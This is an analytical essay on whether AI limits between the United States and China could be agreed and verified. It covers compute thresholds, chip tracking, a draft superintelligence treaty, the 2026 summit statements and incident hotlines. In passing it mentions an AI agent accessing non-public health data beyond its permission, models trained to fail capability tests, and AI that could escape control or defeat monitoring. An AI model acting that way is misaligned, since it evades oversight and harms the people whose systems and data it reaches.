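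The United States does not need to match its rivals to deter them. In *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), the Arms Control Association argues that the existing American force is more than enough to do so. If American leaders accepted this, they could agree to equal limits with Russia while China stayed out, at least until its arsenal grew much larger. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

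For decades the United States and the Soviet Union kept arms control separate from their other disputes, so Nixon could sign SALT I during the Vietnam War. Russia now refuses to discuss nuclear limits without a broader improvement in relations, a condition that may be hard to meet, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. If both hold to these positions, the three countries will be able to negotiate limits only after relations have improved.

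## Whether limits on AI could be agreed and checked

The United States and China are not negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, but in 2026 they resumed official talks about AI. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of dangerous incidents and, by one American official's account, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. None of these commitments limits how powerful either country's AI can become. Whether a stronger agreement could work depends partly on what it would limit, because some limits are much easier to check than others.

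### Uses, capabilities and inputs

| What the agreement limits | Example | What an inspector could observe | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | No AI control of nuclear launch; no weapons that choose their own targets | Manuals, exercises, the controls in a command post | Change the software after the visit |
| A capability | No AI that can break into military networks | Test results from the models a state hands over | Hide the best model, or train a model to fail the test |
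| An input | No training run above a set amount of computing | Chips, buildings, electricity use, records of what the chips did | Hide chips, split a run between small sites, or find better algorithms |

Limits on how AI is used are the hardest to check. An armed drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step. No government would let a rival examine the network that carries its nuclear launch orders. An inspector who did get in might see that two officers must turn keys to launch, but not whether an AI system produced the warning on their screens. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

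A rule against letting machines launch nuclear weapons might hold without inspections, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. Governments would be more tempted to break limits on autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so an army under pressure gains a lot from drones that can finish an attack on their own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the computing used to train AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, which is closer to what people fear, but they write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Testing a finished model may come too late if the danger is that someone will steal it or that it will escape control. Computing is only a rough proxy for capability, but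 it requires hardware that inspectors can find.

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's AI chips and depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and track it from buyer to buyer.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because the danger depends on the number that inspectors miss, not the percentage. Suppose a country has a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and inspectors find 99.9 percent of them. Running at half their top speed, the missing thousand would take about 23 days to perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for training a new model. A run a hundred times larger, closer to the scale of the leading models of 2025, would take more than six years.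 A small counting error would therefore let a state break the limit, but the state could not quickly catch up with the leading models unless its algorithms improved.

The next step is to locate the chips. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a town and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. But a thousand H100s need only a little over a megawatt, about as much as a modest factory might use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, which it describes as hard to detect. Inspectors could also use customs records, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

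Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can run a finished one. If an agreement limited the speed of the connections between groups of chips, a data centre could still answer users' questions but would struggle to train a large model. But the distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and most of the computing in that process is inference.

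Chips could also monitor themselves and send signed reports of the software they run. Scher and colleagues say that these methods are at an early stage and that an owner might defeat them by refusing to update the chips. They assume that inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

That access could also let inspectors learn secrets, a problem that has limited nuclear inspections. A company's training code and data are among its most valuable property, and a military model might contain classified information. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. During training, chips would regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model, which would reveal nothing about it but would prevent the operator from changing its account of the training later. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the declared run and compare the results.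 They could do this on sealed computers inside the data centre that reported only whether the segments matched. If a company had faked 20 of 100 segments to hide forbidden work, checking ten at random would expose it about 90 percent of the time.

But the method works only on chips that inspectors know about. Governments already have satellites, export records, informants and human inspectors. Secure self-monitoring chips and checks that don't expose secrets exist only as designs or early prototypes. The 2025 report on verification mechanisms also warns that it may be very difficult to build a system that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

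### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have written a full draft treaty. It aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence until the world can do so safely, which they say might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. The draft sets these limits:

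| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Very small training runs | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

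The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be practical. At full speed, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. But a cheat could divide the work among many small sites. Fifty sites with 16 chips each could complete 10^24 operations in about two weeks if they worked together perfectly, or in about five months if slow connections cut their speed to a tenth. The draft also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to make this harder.

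Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register every chip in them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval to move chips, and inspectors would oversee the destruction of broken ones. Much of this has precedent. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty gave each other lists of their battleships, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

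Better algorithms could undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. The draft therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence and restricts larger training runs to approved techniques. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre.

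The draft may also be out of date. Its drafters thought it would work if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warned that controlling training would not be enough once existing models could substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive inspections. Rendall and colleagues think this automation may already have begun.

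The draft's decision-making rules have another weakness. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve surprise inspections by consensus. Read literally, this would let either country block a surprise inspection of its own sites, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution. Each country's inspectors could also refuse to approve any of the other's medium-sized training runs, which could help them hold back a rival. Inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body could demand copies of the models.

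If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt its AI projects by other means, so the treaty would still depend partly on the threat of sabotage.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

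At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting repeated the point, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* noted. The statement includes no way to check compliance.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. These are almost identical, but the White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November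 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

The governments' accounts differ more on human control. According to War on the Rocks (2026), China said in its summary of the leaders' meeting that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. The White House's passage on the dialogue and the channel mentions neither point. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

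Before the November exchange, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced AI and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither. As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. They also had not announced a separate date for the exchange. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent expected to advance the dialogue at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so that meeting may have served as the promised exchange.

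Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), says only that the countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. China may have accepted the rule, but Bessent is the only source for that. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

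Bessent's wording is also open to interpretation. A drone that chooses its own targets would break a rule about all military decisions, but perhaps not one about major actions. In another version, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an operation at the start, machines could make every later decision without breaking that rule. Both countries could probably comply without changing their plans. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

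Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of these guardrails. At a separate meeting in China, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN and the military-AI summits

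Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. In 1995 its members added a ban on lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new ban. In late 2025 more than 150 states in the UN General Assembly supported a resolution urging progress towards a legal instrument on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

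UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. According to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), he was still calling that November for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he described as politically unacceptable. The countries with the most advanced military AI have the most to lose from a ban, and any of them can block one under the consensus rule.

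A separate series of summits on military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, aims only for voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The two documents were different, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean that governments had become more hostile to limits. But neither of the leading powers, the United States and China, signed the 2026 declaration, so it will do little to restrain the competition between them.

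### What a hotline can do

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which since 2013 have also handled cyber crises. War on the Rocks says that President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

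The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other and ships had sometimes collided. The agreement required commanders to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks on the other side's ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents. Similar rules could specify how uncrewed ships and aircraft should identify themselves and how far they should stay from a rival's forces.

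Neither measure reduced the number of missiles or ships, and neither needed the inspections that arms control usually requires. A state that secretly exceeds a limit on missiles may gain an advantage, but a navy gains little from an accidental collision. This makes confidence-building measures easier to agree on but also easier to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

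A US-China AI incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test. Without a warning, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would likely use the channel for this kind of unauthorized access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

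But the company would first have to notice the incident and tell its own government. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring this. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The Australian government was not told until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). If news took that long to reach an American ally, a warning to Beijing might arrive long after China had discovered the intrusion and drawn its own conclusions.

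China would also have to believe the warning. A government that attacked deliberately might call it an accident, so the warning would need supporting evidence. Chan suggests that the countries could start by exchanging technical information without revealing sensitive details. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that they have no shared standard for when to report an incident or how to respond.

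A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

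A hotline also can't correct a mistake that nobody suspects. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false AI-written report, a call to Beijing would have helped only if an official had wanted to check the report or explain the operation first. But the channel costs little, and it could be valuable in a crisis that both governments want to end.

### Whether states would accept limits on computing

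Computing power is unusually promising to limit because AI chips are expensive and specialized, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could put strong pressure on everyone else. Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

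AI is among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe find hardest to control, because it has many uses and its military and civilian versions are difficult to tell apart. The draft treaty largely avoids this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for civilian or military use. But everyone would have to give up civilian benefits as well as military ones.

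Some of the people building AI also want it to advance more slowly. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, though he wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. The three men's companies would bear much of the cost of a slowdown, which makes their calls more credible, although rules can protect established companies from new competitors.

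Both governments reacted with suspicion. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. If each side sees a proposal for restraint as a trick by its rival, good verification alone will not produce an agreement.

On 24 September, before his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China had the same position. Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to share it. Xi has spoken more about risk, but his government also criticized the idea of deliberately restricting AI development, and its current five-year plan treats AI as central to technological leadership. In Shenzhen, Trump said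 both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". VOA reports that he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit there.

The American lead makes an equal limit harder to negotiate. Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", and a leader who believes that will not want to give up an advantage. China would not want to freeze its position while it is behind. The draft treaty's low threshold would partly address this problem, because models from both countries already exceeded it in 2025, so neither country could train a new model on that scale. But countries could keep running their existing models, and the United States would still have the better ones. China would probably demand something in return, such as access to American chips.

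Washington is moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, it tightened restrictions on China's remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent says China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to have because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, chip supply will be less concentrated and the United States will find it harder to estimate China's computing power.

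The speed of AI progress is another obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate SALT I. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall about fifteenfold in that time, and a limit that was strict at the start of talks could be far too loose by the end. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. This would help only if the two governments continued to trust the arrangement.

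The best reason to think the two countries might accept limits is that both could suffer if AI escaped human control. In Root's models, too, cooperation was possible only after he included shared dangers of this kind. For now, neither government seems worried enough to give up much. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel in the autumn that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

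A serious accident could change that quickly, just as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. But governments would then need ways to verify an agreement. The report on verification mechanisms lists several that will be ready in time only if research starts early. American and Chinese engineers could begin by testing inspections at one data centre in each country, without slowing AI development in either.
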